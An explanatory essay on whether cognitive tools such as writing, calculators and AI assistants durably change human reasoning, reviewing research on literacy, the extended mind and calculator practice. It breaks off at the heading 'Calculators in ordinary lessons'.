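# Do cognitive tools change human reasoning? The evidence and its meaning for AI-assisted thought

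## What it means for a tool to change thinking

A cognitive tool is an external aid that does or supports part of a mental task. Writing stores what a person would otherwise have to remember. A calculator does arithmetic, a search engine finds facts, and an AI assistant can summarise a document, draft an argument or recommend a decision. Few researchers dispute that people often perform better with such tools. They disagree about whether someone who has used a tool for a long time thinks better, worse or the same without it. Psychologists, education researchers and philosophers have all studied this question, which has drawn new attention since large language models (the AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) came into wide use.

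Plato's *Phaedrus* contains an early statement of the worry. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth presents his invention of letters to the king, Thamus, and promises that it will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus expects the opposite, because people who learn to write will trust marks outside themselves and stop practising their memory. He tells Theuth that he has invented "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding" (Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation). Thamus also predicts that Theuth's pupils will read a great deal without instruction and will seem to know things they don't.

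Thamus makes two predictions here, and they need separate tests. Memory might weaken from lack of practice, and readers might misjudge how much they know. The second could happen even if their memories stayed as good as ever. Socrates adds that written words seem intelligent, but a reader who questions them gets the same answer every time. That complaint does not apply to an AI assistant, which will answer follow-up questions. Plato offers no evidence for any of these claims, and Phaedrus teases Socrates for making up stories of Egypt. Still, Theuth and Thamus could both be right. An Egyptian may have more facts available than any of his ancestors when he has a scroll with him, but remember less than they did when he doesn't.

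### Effects with a tool and effects of a tool

The usual names for these two possibilities, effects with a tool and effects of a tool, come from *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991). An effect with a tool is the difference it makes to a person's performance while they are using it, and an effect of a tool is the difference that past use makes to what they can do without it. The paper's example is a practised abacus operator, who does arithmetic better with an abacus (an effect with) and may later do it better without one, having learned to carry out the procedure mentally (an effect of). The paper calls whatever remains a "cognitive residue".

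Using a tool may leave no residue. Salomon and colleagues point out that a pencil or a slide rule can transform what it means to remember or to calculate without making its owner any better at doing either unaided. Substitution occurs when a tool does the work and leaves the user's unaided performance unchanged or weaker.

Salomon's *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology* describes the residues as "durable and generalizable", meaning that they last well beyond the period of use and carry over to other tasks. Psychologists call this carrying over transfer. It is near when the new task resembles the practised one and far when it does not. A pupil shows near transfer if, after writing essays with a program that prompts for counterarguments, they include counterarguments in an essay written by hand. If the same pupil also started to spot flaws in the design of a chemistry experiment,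 that would be far transfer, and much more surprising.

Measuring a tool's effect takes care because people also change as they practise, grow up and get used to the test. Suppose two groups of pupils both average 50 points on a test of some skill. Both then practise for a month, one with a tool and the other (the control group) without, and everyone retakes the test without tools.

| Group | Start, unaided | During practice | End, unaided |
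|---|---|---|---|
| Tool group | 50 | 80 (with the tool) | 52 |
| Control group | 50 | 55 (without it) | 60 |

During practice the tool group scores 25 points higher than the control group (80 − 55), which is the effect with the tool. At the end it scores 8 points lower (52 − 60), so the effect of the tool is −8. A teacher who had followed only the tool group would have seen its score rise from 50 to 52 and decided that the tool did a little good, or at worst no harm. The teacher would need the control group to see that pupils who did the work themselves gained 10 points from a month of practice.

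Comparing the tool group's 80 with its own 52 is misleading in a different way, because it suggests that the pupils lost 28 points' worth of skill. They never had the skill to score 80 on their own, and they finished 2 points above where they started. The −8 is learning they missed. In a group of experienced adults, the same −8 could mean that people were getting worse at a skill they once had, and researchers need starting scores to tell the two situations apart. Starting scores also let researchers compare gains when the groups begin at different levels. Here the difference in gains is 2 − 10, which is again −8. Random assignment does more, because it also tends to even out differences that a starting test doesn't measure, such as motivation.

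The measured effect also depends on how the control group spends the month. These pupils practised unaided. If they had played football instead and stayed at 50, the tool's effect would have been +2 rather than −8. Both figures would be correct, because −8 is the effect on someone who would otherwise have practised without the tool, and +2 is the effect on someone who would otherwise not have practised at all. When people disagree about whether a tool is good or bad for the mind, they are quite often making different comparisons. Neither figure measures whether the effect lasts, which would require testing the pupils again months later.

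Comparisons this clean are rare for old tools. Writing is everywhere in the societies that have it and usually arrives with schooling. Salomon and colleagues could cite only one exception, a study of literacy among the Vai of Liberia. Computers looked more promising for such comparisons in 1991 because most people had barely used one, but the results were mixed. Some studies found that skills carried over to work away from the computer, some found no carryover, and some found it only in the strongest students.

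Salomon and colleagues favoured an explanation based on how people had used the programs. Skills can carry over after a great deal of varied practice, more than most lessons or experiments provide. They can also do so when users deliberately identify the strategy they are using, which people who just want to finish a task seldom do. Rachel Mintz's doctoral research at Tel Aviv University offers some support. Among students who worked with a fully interactive simulation of an ecosystem, those who reported more effort tended to do better. With a non-interactive version, students' initial ability was the better predictor. This evidence is only suggestive, because it is a correlation with self-reported effort.

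Effort seems to matter even for the effect with a tool. In *Person-plus*, Perkins (1993) disputes what he calls the "fingertip effect", the belief that people will exploit a tool's possibilities once it is within reach. Word processors make it easy to restructure a whole essay, but students mostly used them to fix spelling and grammar and get a neat printout. Experienced writers did restructure their work, but they had already been doing so by hand. Findings like these led Salomon and colleagues to ask whether teachers and designers could deliberately produce a residue, instead of asking whether technology affects the mind.

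### Skills and basic abilities

Even a well-measured −8 does not show whether the pupils lack a skill or a basic ability. *Is AI making us stupid?*, a short review of the evidence by Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the two. A skill is a learned competence that practice maintains, such as long division or flying an aeroplane. A basic ability is a general capacity that many tasks draw on, such as selective attention or working memory, which holds information in mind while we use it. The review is about cognitive offloading, which means using an external aid to reduce the mental work a task demands. It claims that people who offload whole tasks to AI will fail to acquire the relevant skills, or will lose them, but that their basic abilities will probably be less affected.

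The argument about skills is that people acquire and keep them by practising, so someone who has a machine do the work instead should expect to learn less and forget more. Cash and colleagues cite an experiment in which pupils who had practised mathematics with an answer-giving AI later did worse without it, and a study of endoscopists whose detection rates fell in cases where they had no AI. Psychologists' research on how practice builds skill, which goes back over a century, would support the prediction even without these studies.

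For basic abilities, Cash and colleagues have to argue indirectly, from research on cognitive training. People who train on a memory or attention task get better at it, but they show little far transfer, which is the improvement on dissimilar tasks that one would expect if the underlying ability had grown. A review that Cash and colleagues cite concludes that where training does change cognition, people mostly use their existing capacity more efficiently rather than gain more. If deliberate exercise does so little to enlarge working memory, then exercising it less in everyday life should not shrink it much either.

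That last step is the weak point, because a capacity can be hard to raise and easy to lower. A plant that already gets enough water won't grow faster with more, but it will still die in a drought. Training studies test the effect of adding mental exercise to ordinary life. They provide much less evidence about removing exercise for years, which is what heavy use of an AI assistant might amount to. Cash and colleagues note that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, so these abilities are not fixed, and they leave open whether long-term offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could have an influence of similar size. They also list as unknown how far a person's level of skill before AI arrives protects against decay, whether refresher training would help, and how offloading affects people's disposition to think. People could lose that disposition even if their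 skills and basic abilities remained intact.

Nobody has yet run the studies that would settle whether AI has lasting effects on thinking. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) searched separately for recent empirical papers on AI and found 22. All were one-off studies, and only two had any component that lasted weeks. The review looked only for harms, so it cannot show whether AI does more harm than good. An article from the Rotman School of Management argues that the demonstrated effects of digital technology in general on memory and attention were temporary, and that people who infer lasting damage from them are assuming it. That seems a fair criticism of the alarmists, but it isn't evidence of safety, because few long studies have been done.

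Even if Cash and colleagues are right that only skills are at risk, the loss could be serious. With a calculator, people may get worse at long division, but AI assistants can take over much more. Evan Risko, one of the review's four authors, said in Time (2026) that offloading is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours", and the magazine lists analysing information, generating ideas and making decisions among the things people can now hand over. Weighing evidence and finding flaws in an argument look like learned skills that need practice. If they are, a person could lose much of what most people mean by thinking well, even with their working memory intact.

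How a tool affects later thinking depends largely on which part of a task a person offloads. Cash and colleagues describe a student with a mathematics problem who might have the AI submit an answer, review the AI's solution, ask for an explanation along with it, or ask only for a hint about how to begin. The student who submits the AI's answer gets no practice and the one who takes a hint gets nearly all of it, so the argument from practice predicts that the same program will have quite different lasting effects on them. Knowing only that a student "used AI" is therefore little help in predicting what that student will be able to do later.

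### Whether the tool is part of the thinker

All of this assumes that we should measure performance without the tool. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives a reason to doubt that. It begins with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Good evidence suggests that players press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit, so rotating it on the screen does a job that mental rotation would otherwise do. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

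Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum, reads "53rd Street" and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory, because the stored information guides their actions in the same way. They limit this claim to notebooks used as Otto uses his. When the notebook is relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it. He can easily get at the information, and he automatically accepts what he reads. He also consciously endorsed each entry in the past, though they are less sure that this last condition is necessary.

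If that is right, the invented experiment looks unfair. Otto's competence drops without his notebook, as Inga's would if a surgeon removed part of her brain, and nobody would measure Inga's ability by testing her after the operation. On this view, the final test removes part of what the tool group thinks with and leaves the control group intact. Perkins had made a similar complaint about education. An engineer designing a bridge thinks with tables of material strengths, drawings, a calculator and design software, and it takes this combination of person and tools, which Perkins calls the person-plus, to build the bridge. But "schools mount a persistent campaign to make the person-plus a person-solo", and then test students without their tools.

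Clark has applied the idea to AI. In an interview quoted on the website of Downes, who writes about learning and knowledge, Clark expects people to extend their minds routinely with "more personalized A.I.", and says that outside information counts as part of the mind if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) connected an OpenAI model to a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications so that it could answer questions about his philosophy. They asked whether the result was an extended cognitive system and concluded that it was not. That conclusion applies only to the machine and leaves open the status of its human users, but it suggests that even the view's best-known defender does not think drawing on an outside store is enough by itself.

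Someone who accepts the extended mind can still have good reasons to test people without their tools. Clark and Chalmers grant that the brain and body are a portable package of resources "of interest in its own right". Their argument also covers a tool only if it is reliably available. In 1998, they thought the internet would fail several of their conditions for most people.

One reason unaided performance matters is that the tool may be absent. Salomon and colleagues relied on this in 1991, when intelligent software was far less common than pencil and paper. The argument is weaker now that anyone with a phone can reach an AI assistant. Their other argument, that many problems come up in the middle of other thinking, has held up better. A writer may wonder what a reader will make of a sentence, or how a new opinion fits with what they believed last year, and would hardly get through a paragraph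 if they had to consult something each time.

Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who once wrote "51st Street" by mistake as the museum's address. On their account, his notebook is as much a part of his mind as Otto's is, so he believes the museum is on 51st Street and walks to the wrong place. Otto and his twin wrote their own entries, but most of what an AI assistant produces is new to the user, who has never endorsed it. Automatic acceptance helps make a notebook part of Otto's mind, but it is much riskier with an AI assistant. Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept a tool's output even though their own judgement or a check would have shown it to be wrong.

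Sometimes a tool's output is correct but someone still has to judge it, because the tool may have answered a slightly different question from the one that mattered. Salomon and colleagues imagined a diagnostic system so good that the novice doctor using it only enters data. On what they call the systemic view, which considers only the joint result, this is fine as long as the diagnoses are right. On what they call the analytic view, which looks at the human share of the work, the doctor has stopped contributing and cannot tell a good diagnosis from a bad one when that is needed.

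When a tool is always available, rarely errs and needs no supervision, the extended-mind objection seems right, and it makes sense to measure how well people perform with the tool. Hardly anyone minds that most adults cannot work out a square root on paper. It is harder to say how much unaided skill people need when a tool does not meet those conditions, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Someone who has forgotten how to do long division can still check a calculator's answer by multiplying it by the divisor, as long as they remember how to multiply.

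## What learning to read changes

The best evidence that a cognitive tool can durably change its users comes from adults who never learned to read. They are hard to find in countries where almost everyone has been to school, but in the 1970s some still lived in rural Portugal, alongside people of the same background who had learned to read only as adults.

Morais, Cary and colleagues (1979, *Does awareness of speech as a sequence of phones arise spontaneously?*) tested 30 adults who could not read and 30 who had learned late, in a poor farming district. The late readers had taken classes run by the government, the army or their employers, all at age 15 or older. An experimenter said a made-up word and asked the person either to add a particular sound at the beginning or to remove the first sound. For example, someone adding "p" had to turn *osa* into *posa*. Everyone first did 15 practice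 items, with corrections.

The illiterate adults answered correctly 19% of the time on made-up words, and the late readers 72%. Half of the illiterate adults got all ten items wrong, but none of the late readers did. Both groups did better with real words, but those are a poorer test because someone who hears *uva* (grape) can arrive at *chuva* (rain) by searching memory for a similar-sounding word, without splitting the word into sounds.

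In a companion experiment, 12 illiterate people from the same area managed to reverse the order of two syllables 48% of the time, but two single sounds only 9% of the time. The illiterate adults could take speech apart, but only into fairly large pieces, so they had not simply misunderstood the game.

Nobody had anything to read during these tests, so the gap between the groups may be an effect of literacy, not just an effect with it. People who sign up for reading classes may be quicker or keener than people who don't, which probably explains some of the gap. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because eight of the late readers had failed to earn a certificate and still averaged 55%. The age at which people learned also made little difference. Those who learned to read after 25 scored 71%, and those who learned earlier scored 75%.

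A study in China avoided the problem of who chooses to take a class. Chinese characters can be read without analysing a word into consonants and vowels, and whether Chinese adults had also learned an alphabetic spelling at school depended on when they were born. Read, Zhang and colleagues compared adults who had learned one with adults who had not in *The ability to manipulate speech sounds depends on knowing alphabetic writing* (1986), using the tasks from the Portuguese study. The two groups were similar in education and experience. Adults who knew only characters scored 21%, although they had been reading for about forty years, and those who also knew the alphabet scored 83%. The groups differed in age, which is a weakness, but a different one from that of the Portuguese study, and the two studies found very similar scores. Together they suggest that the change comes from learning an alphabet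 and not from literacy in general.

### How an alphabet changes what people notice

To read "cat" and "bat", a learner has to notice that each word has three sounds and that only the first differs. Conversation never requires this, because speakers attend to what the words mean and can tell "cat" from "bat" without knowing how.

Illiterate adults can hear the difference between similar speech sounds. *How Literacy Acquisition Affects the Illiterate Mind* (Huettig and Mishra, 2014), a review of research on adults with little or no reading ability, describes an experiment in which illiterate and literate people sorted artificial syllables into "ba" and "da" in very similar ways. Learning to read gives people conscious access to the sounds they already distinguish, which psychologists call phonemic awareness.

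Illiterate adults find it harder to ignore what a word means when judging how long it is. In *Semantic interference on a phonological task in illiterate subjects*, participants judged which of two words took longer to say. An English version might pair "whale" with "ladybird", where the larger animal has the shorter name. Literate adults did better than illiterate adults on misleading pairs like this, and also on pairs where the objects' sizes gave no clue.

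People develop some awareness of speech sounds without learning to read. *Degree of Illiteracy and Phonological and Metaphonological Skills in Unschooled Adults* (Loureiro, Willadino Braga and colleagues, 2004) found that 97 illiterate and semiliterate Brazilians could recognise rhymes relatively well, but that their awareness of single sounds depended strongly on how well they could read letters and words. *We Do Not Have Language at Our House* (Alcock, Ngorosho and colleagues, 2009) studied 108 children in rural East Africa, some of them out of school, and likewise found that basic awareness comes before literacy and that learning to read then improves it.

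The change can also last for decades. Lukatela and colleagues (1995), whose study Huettig and Mishra summarise, tested elderly speakers of Serbo-Croat who had never been to school. Some had attended compulsory reading courses during the Second World War, for a month at most. More than 40 years later, only those who had taken the courses did well on tests of phonemic awareness. They may have kept using the alphabet in small ways, such as reading a sign or a label, so the study does not prove that the skill survives without practice. Even so, few interventions in psychology have produced such a large difference decades after so little teaching.

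Readers also pick up some visual habits. Readers of the Latin alphabet have to tell "b" from "d", although for most purposes an object and its mirror image are the same thing. Illiterate adults have more trouble telling mirror images apart, even when the shapes are not letters. Literate Urdu speakers, who read from right to left, also tend to name a row of pictures from right to left, while illiterate Urdu speakers show no such preference.

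### What happens in the brain

Brain imaging supports the idea that reading reorganises existing systems for sight and speech. Dehaene and colleagues (2010) scanned 10 illiterate adults, 22 adults who had learned to read in adulthood and 31 who had learned at school. A region on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere responded much more to written words in the readers than in the illiterate adults. Researchers often call it the visual word form area, though some object to the name because the region also responds to pictures and takes part in other tasks. The response rose sharply between the illiterate adults and the late readers, then levelled off as reading improved further. When listening to spoken sentences, readers also showed more activity than illiterate adults in a region that processes speech sounds. This suggests that learning to read affects how the brain handles speech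 even without text, which fits the behavioural results.

Huettig and Mishra advise caution about these results. Only ten participants were illiterate, and all ten were Brazilian, while many of the readers were Portuguese. Some of the ten had attended reading classes without much success, so they may have differed from the late readers in how easily they learn. With a single round of scans, the study cannot show whether reading caused the differences or they were already there.

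To see what learning to read changes, researchers have to test the same people before and after they learn. In *Training-related changes in early visual processing of functionally illiterate adults*, Boltzmann and Rüsseler (2013) tested 20 German adults before and after an intensive literacy course. They measured an electrical brain response that peaks less than a fifth of a second after a word appears. During the course, the participants' reading and writing improved, and their response to words and word-like strings grew by about 11%. Their response to strings of symbols stayed the same. Ten similar adults who had only low-intensity teaching showed no change in either reading or brain response.

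This is better evidence of cause than a single comparison, but it concerns a smaller step in learning to read, because all of these adults had spent years at school and could already read a little. Before the course began, their brain response to words was no smaller than that of ordinary readers, contrary to what the researchers had expected, so a bigger response cannot simply mean better reading. The study shows that teaching can still change an adult's brain response to print, but it provides little evidence about people learning letters for the first time.

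### Whether readers lose anything

Dehaene and colleagues suggested that written words compete with faces for space in the visual system. If so, learning to read could make people worse at recognising faces. Behavioural experiments have not shown this so far. In one, illiterate adults made more errors than literate adults in recognising faces. In another, with participants from a single Indian village, the two groups recognised emotions in faces equally well.

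An older worry, voiced by Thamus in the *Phaedrus*, is that reading weakens memory. When Scribner and Cole had 80 people in Liberia retell folk stories, the illiterate adults remembered the same amount as the literate ones. On standard memory tests, illiterate people usually do worse. In one Portuguese study, they could repeat strings of about four digits, while people with four years of school could repeat five and people with nine years could repeat seven. People practice with material like this at school but mostly not in village life, so the result probably exaggerates the difference in everyday memory.

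Reyes-García, Pyhälä and colleagues (2016), in *Schooling, Local Knowledge and Working Memory*, tried to make the test fairer by using word lists drawn from local plants, game and market goods. They tested 94 adults in three hunter-gatherer societies, in the Congo Basin, Borneo and the Bolivian Amazon. Over three attempts at a 16-word list, schooled people recalled a total of 30.5 words on average and unschooled people 30.3. But schooled people more often kept to the order in which they had heard the words, while unschooled people more often grouped words by meaning. Literacy was less strongly associated with these habits than schooling was.

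This evidence doesn't support Thamus, but it doesn't entirely refute him either, because he was comparing readers with people who trained their memories in a culture without books. An illiterate person in modern Portugal has not necessarily had that training. Still, researchers have looked for a mental task on which illiterate people reliably do better than readers, and Huettig and Mishra doubt that anyone will find one.

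### Claims that writing made people logical

Phonemic awareness is a modest gain, since people talk well without it. In the 1960s and 1970s several scholars claimed much more for writing. Jack Goody and Ian Watt argued that the spread of the alphabet in ancient Greece laid the basis for new kinds of logical operation. Writing preserves what somebody said, so others can go back and criticise it. Walter Ong held that writing turns language into an object that people can reflect on, and that printing led to a new form of intellectual inquiry.

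The psychologist David Olson applied the idea to individuals. He argued that literate people learn to treat meaning as contained in the words themselves, apart from who is speaking and why, and that they can therefore work out what follows from a set of statements without first asking whether the statements are true.

In *Unpackaging literacy*, Scribner and Cole (1978) found these ideas intriguing but thought the evidence was of the wrong kind. Goody, Watt and Ong drew on the history of whole societies, which is weak evidence about how an individual thinks. People may have needed writing to invent a certain style of argument that a pupil can now learn by talking with a teacher. The psychological experiments compared schooled children with unschooled ones, or small children with educated adults, so they could not isolate the effect of reading from that of the many other things pupils learn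 at school.

### Luria in Uzbekistan

Alexander Luria, a Soviet psychologist, had already studied individuals. In 1931 and 1932 he visited Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, where the government was opening schools and collectivising farms, and compared illiterate villagers with people who had some schooling or worked on the new collective farms.

One of Luria's problems ran: "cotton grows well where it is hot and dry. England is cold and damp." Could cotton grow there? Illiterate villagers tended to say that they didn't know. One replied that, going by Luria's words, cotton shouldn't grow in England, "But I would have to know what spring is like there". This villager drew the right conclusion but declined to vouch for it, which seems reasonable for someone who had never been to England.

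Other interviews produced similar responses. Luria's team told one man that one village was four times closer than another, when he knew it was farther away. He protested that he had never studied and could not solve such a problem. After hearing it again, he divided twenty kilometres by four and got five. In a sorting task, participants had to pick out the item that did not belong from a glass, a saucepan, a bottle and a pair of spectacles. The expected answer was the spectacles. One participant picked the bottle, saying vodka is harmful, and kept that answer even after the experimenter explained that the glass, the saucepan and the bottle were all vessels. People with only a year or two of school found it easy to sort by category.

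Luria concluded that literacy and the new way of life together caused a "radical reorganization" of people's thinking. His interviews can't separate the effects of the two, because the groups differed in schooling, work and contact with the Soviet state as well as in reading.

There are also doubts about how Luria reported the expedition. In 1934 he wrote that, with very few exceptions, the people he examined succumbed to optical illusions "just as we do", but in his 1976 book he wrote that illiterate villagers were largely immune to them. Kurt Koffka, the psychologist who had run those experiments, disagreed with him about the results, and historians have suggested that Luria was too eager to prove that culture shapes perception. These doubts concern the illusions, not the syllogisms, but they are still a reason not to rely heavily on Luria alone.

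Later work helps to explain what he saw. In Liberia, Scribner and Cole gave illiterate adults a syllogism that began by stating that all houses in Liberia are made of iron. Many rejected the statement because they knew it was false. They did much better when the first statement was that all stones on the moon are blue, because they had no opinion about that. Evidently they could reason from a premise but lacked the convention, familiar from exams, of accepting one for the sake of the exercise.

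### The Vai script

In their Liberian research, Scribner and Cole tried to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. About 150 years earlier, the Vai people had invented their own script, in which each character stands for a syllable. No school taught it. Learners, almost all of them men, asked a friend or relative for help, memorised the characters and practised on personal letters. They could usually write a letter of their own within two months. Readers and non-readers led much the same lives, which gave Scribner and Cole a comparison that earlier researchers had lacked.

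*Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) describes three stages of work, beginning with a survey of more than 700 adults. The survey included the sorting and verbal reasoning tasks on which other psychologists had based their claims about literacy. People with more years of formal schooling did better, but those who could read and write Vai did no better than those who could not read at all.

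Next they tested a narrower idea, that literacy makes people better at analysing language. The tasks included defining words, explaining what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence and reasoning from syllogisms. Vai readers did slightly better on some tasks, such as explaining the grammatical error, but not on all of them. People who did well on one task were also hardly more likely to do well on another, which counts against the idea that the tasks all draw on a single ability that literacy improves.

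After a year of this, Scribner and Cole reversed their method. They watched what people used the script for, worked out which skills those uses required, and designed tests of the same skills that involved no reading or writing.

People most often used the Vai script to write letters. A letter-writer has to tell an absent reader everything the reader needs to know, and a good Vai letter first announces what it is about. After the greetings, the sample that Scribner and Cole print begins, "This is your information." So Scribner and Cole taught people a simple board game, in which two players race counters over coloured stripes, and asked them to explain it without the board to someone who had never seen it. Men who could write Vai gave much more of the relevant information than men who could not, both face to face and in a dictated letter. Those who could write Vai also almost always began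 with a general description of the game, as they would have begun a letter.

Scribner and Cole got the idea for the second test from watching men struggle to read. Vai text has no spaces between words and does not mark tone, which can change the meaning of a syllable. Readers say a string of syllables aloud in different ways, keeping the syllables in mind until they "click into meaningful units". Scribner and Cole played recordings of sentences, some with pauses between words and others with pauses between syllables, and asked listeners to repeat each sentence and answer a question about it. Vai readers had no advantage when the pauses came between words, but when they came between syllables, advanced readers did better than everyone else, including people who had been reading for fewer years.

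These findings are also correlational, but a tendency for people who explain things well to take up letter-writing would not easily account for the details. Advanced readers did better only on the kind of sentence that resembles reading Vai, while general quickness should have helped them with both kinds.

### Literacy as a practice

Scribner and Cole concluded that literacy is best understood as a practice, like weaving or playing the piano. In a practice, people carry out a series of actions towards some goal, using a particular technology and the knowledge that goes with it. With repetition, they get better at the skills involved and can apply them to similar tasks. In the terms of the previous section, literacy gave the Vai near transfer but no far transfer.

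On this view, what people do with writing matters more than whether they can write, and the Vai did rather little with it. They wrote letters, recorded gifts at funerals and kept accounts. In a sample of literate men, 78% had never exchanged a letter with a stranger. A few wrote family histories or collected maxims, but Scribner and Cole rarely found a text written to examine an idea or argue for a conclusion. They expected someone who analyses texts critically to develop different skills from someone who learns the same texts by heart. They also thought that where people use writing in many complicated ways, the resulting skills might apply so widely that they would look like a general ability.

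The Vai research refutes the idea that reading and writing make people more logical regardless of what they read and write. It leaves open whether years of critical reading and essay-writing would have this effect, because Vai readers seldom used their script that way. Scribner and Cole concluded that teachers who want pupils to reason well should choose lessons for that purpose, rather than assume that essay-writing will teach it.

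### Literacy or schooling?

Huettig and Mishra doubt that anyone can separate literacy from schooling this neatly. Somebody has to teach the Vai script, and they think it very unlikely that learning from a relative is completely different from learning in a classroom. They also point out that the script is unlike most modern ones because a reader can recover the message only roughly. Goody and Olson had also objected that literacy changes a society over centuries, so comparing readers with non-readers cannot reveal its full effects.

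The argument about teaching is weaker against the main Vai result than it might seem. If learning the script includes a little schooling, Vai readers ought to have gained a little of what schooling gives, which should have biased the comparison towards finding an advantage. Scribner and Cole found none in sorting or verbal reasoning. The script's oddity is a more serious problem, since a fluent reader of English or Hindi gets through far more text than a Vai reader puzzling out a letter. Goody and Olson may well be right about societies, since a law code or a scientific journal can change how a whole country settles disputes. But that would benefit illiterate citizens as well, and it is mostly an effect with writing, so it would not show that learning to read changes how an individual thinks without a text at hand.

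Huettig and Mishra doubt that the effects of reading and schooling can be cleanly separated, but they offer a rough division. They attribute phonemic awareness, skill at repeating made-up words, and certain habits of visual attention mainly to reading, and performance on syllogisms, abstract problems and digit strings mainly to formal education. This division is close to Scribner and Cole's earlier conclusion and fits the evidence from Portugal, China and Liberia. How much schooling raises test scores is a separate question for research on intelligence.

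Two recent studies report that illiterate people do worse on a much wider range of tasks, which appears at first to be new evidence that learning to read has large effects. Strangmann, Briceño and colleagues (2025), in *The association between multilingualism and cognitive function*, analysed tests of about 2,500 older people in India with at most four years of schooling. Illiterate people scored lower in every area, by between about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) in memory and about half of one in language, even after the researchers adjusted for years of education, parents' education and household spending.

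Because everyone in the sample had little schooling, this is a better comparison than most. But it compares people at a single point in time, around age 70, and relies on their own reports of whether they could read. A child who learns to read after a few months of poor teaching may have been unusually able or had unusual help. An old person whose mind is failing may also have lost the ability to read, and the survey included extra people at high risk of cognitive impairment. Either would produce a gap between readers and non-readers even if literacy had no effect on the other abilities.

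In *Literacy predicts performance on a second-order false-belief task*, Gedik, De la Garza and Dabrowska (2026) tested how well people reason about what others believe. They read stories aloud, with drawings, to 41 illiterate and 35 literate women in Turkey. In one story, a boy puts a chocolate bar in a drawer and leaves the room. His sister moves it to a toy box, but he sees her through a window without her knowing. The researchers then asked where the sister thinks he will look for it. The correct answer is the drawer, because she doesn't know that he saw her. Participants scored a point only if they answered this question and two control questions about the story correctly. The literate women earned 81% of the available points and the illiterate women about 20%.

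Gedik and colleagues report that reading speed accounted for 49% of the variation in scores on a more detailed scale, but this result cannot separate the effect of reading from that of schooling. The literate women had spent 17 years in education on average, and the illiterate women well under one. Reading speed and years of education were so closely correlated (0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match) that the researchers could not put both in one analysis. When they used education in place of reading speed, they got very similar results. They acknowledge this limitation and say that they use "literacy" to include the schooling that comes with it.

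Some of the illiterate women may also have had trouble following the story. One control question asked where the chocolate bar was now, and only 48% of them answered it correctly, compared with 97% of the literate women. The researchers suspect that some were confused by the drawings, which used conventions such as speech bubbles. On just the belief questions, across both stories, the illiterate women got 51% right and the literate women 84%, a much smaller gap than the one between 20% and 81%. Many of the illiterate women had also led very restricted lives, in which male relatives handled any business outside the home, so they had less practice dealing with strangers who know different things.

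Settling the matter would take an experiment. Huettig and Mishra recommend following young adults through reading courses and testing them before, during and after. Ideally, researchers would also assign places by lottery and let those who lost start later. Researchers may not have long to do this. In 2014, Huettig and Mishra estimated that illiteracy in India would disappear within about 30 years if literacy kept rising at its recent pace.

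## Calculators, the abacus and mental arithmetic

The effects of calculators are easier to test than those of literacy, because a teacher can give calculators to one class and not to another. Researchers began running such experiments in the 1970s, when pocket calculators were becoming cheap enough for schools and many people feared that children would stop learning arithmetic. The abacus is a useful comparison because people who have trained on one for years can often calculate just as well without it.

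### How a calculator displaces practice

People often remember an answer better when they have produced it themselves than when they have read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. A child who works out 7 × 8 by adding up eights is slow at first, but after enough repetitions remembers that it is 56. A child who types the problem into a calculator sees the same question and answer, but may remember the answer less well because they didn't produce it.

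*Why Do The Math?* (Pyke, LeFevre and Isaacs, 2008) tested whether this applies to calculators. Adults already know ordinary sums, so the experiment used sums with letters, such as A + 4 = E (E is four letters after A). Thirty-two students practised six of these in their heads, 36 times each, and another six on a laptop that worked as a letter calculator. With both methods, the full sum appeared on the screen for a second and a half after each answer. The students then took a test, without the calculator, on a mix of practised and new sums.

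After practising sums in their heads, students were about 10% more accurate on those sums than on new ones. After practising with the calculator, they were no more accurate on the practised sums than on new ones. Response times suggest that they were still counting through the alphabet to solve the sums they had practised on the calculator. Someone who counts takes longer to add 4 than to add 2, but someone who remembers the answer does not. Adding 4 still took students longer on the sums practised with the calculator, but not on those practised mentally.

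The students seem not to have realised this. After calculator practice they estimated that they had memorised 3.9 of the six sums, compared with 3.3 after mental practice. Thamus predicted something similar when he said that readers would seem to know things they didn't. The test came straight after practice, so the experiment did not measure how long the disadvantage lasts.

Children who already know many multiplication facts seem to lose less by using a calculator. Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz had third graders (about eight or nine years old) spend a class period on multiplication problems. Some children worked out the answers and others read them from a calculator, and everyone used a calculator to check. According to Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008), children who knew few multiplication facts did better on a later test if they had worked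 the answers out. For children who knew more, the method made no difference. The calculator group had completed more problems with fewer errors in class, so the weaker children in that group did worse on the test despite having seen more correct answers.

A likely explanation is that a child who knows 7 × 8 thinks "56" while typing the problem into a calculator. Trying to recall something makes it easier to recall later, and *Expediting arithmetic automaticity* (Pyke, Bourque and LeFevre, 2018) discusses this effect in relation to arithmetic. A child who doesn't know the answer has nothing to recall and learns only what they pick up from the display. This would also explain why the calculator held back the university students, who knew the alphabet but had never learned that G + 4 is K. On this account, knowing the particular answers protects people, and being good at the subject in general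 is not enough.

### Calculators in ordinary lessons

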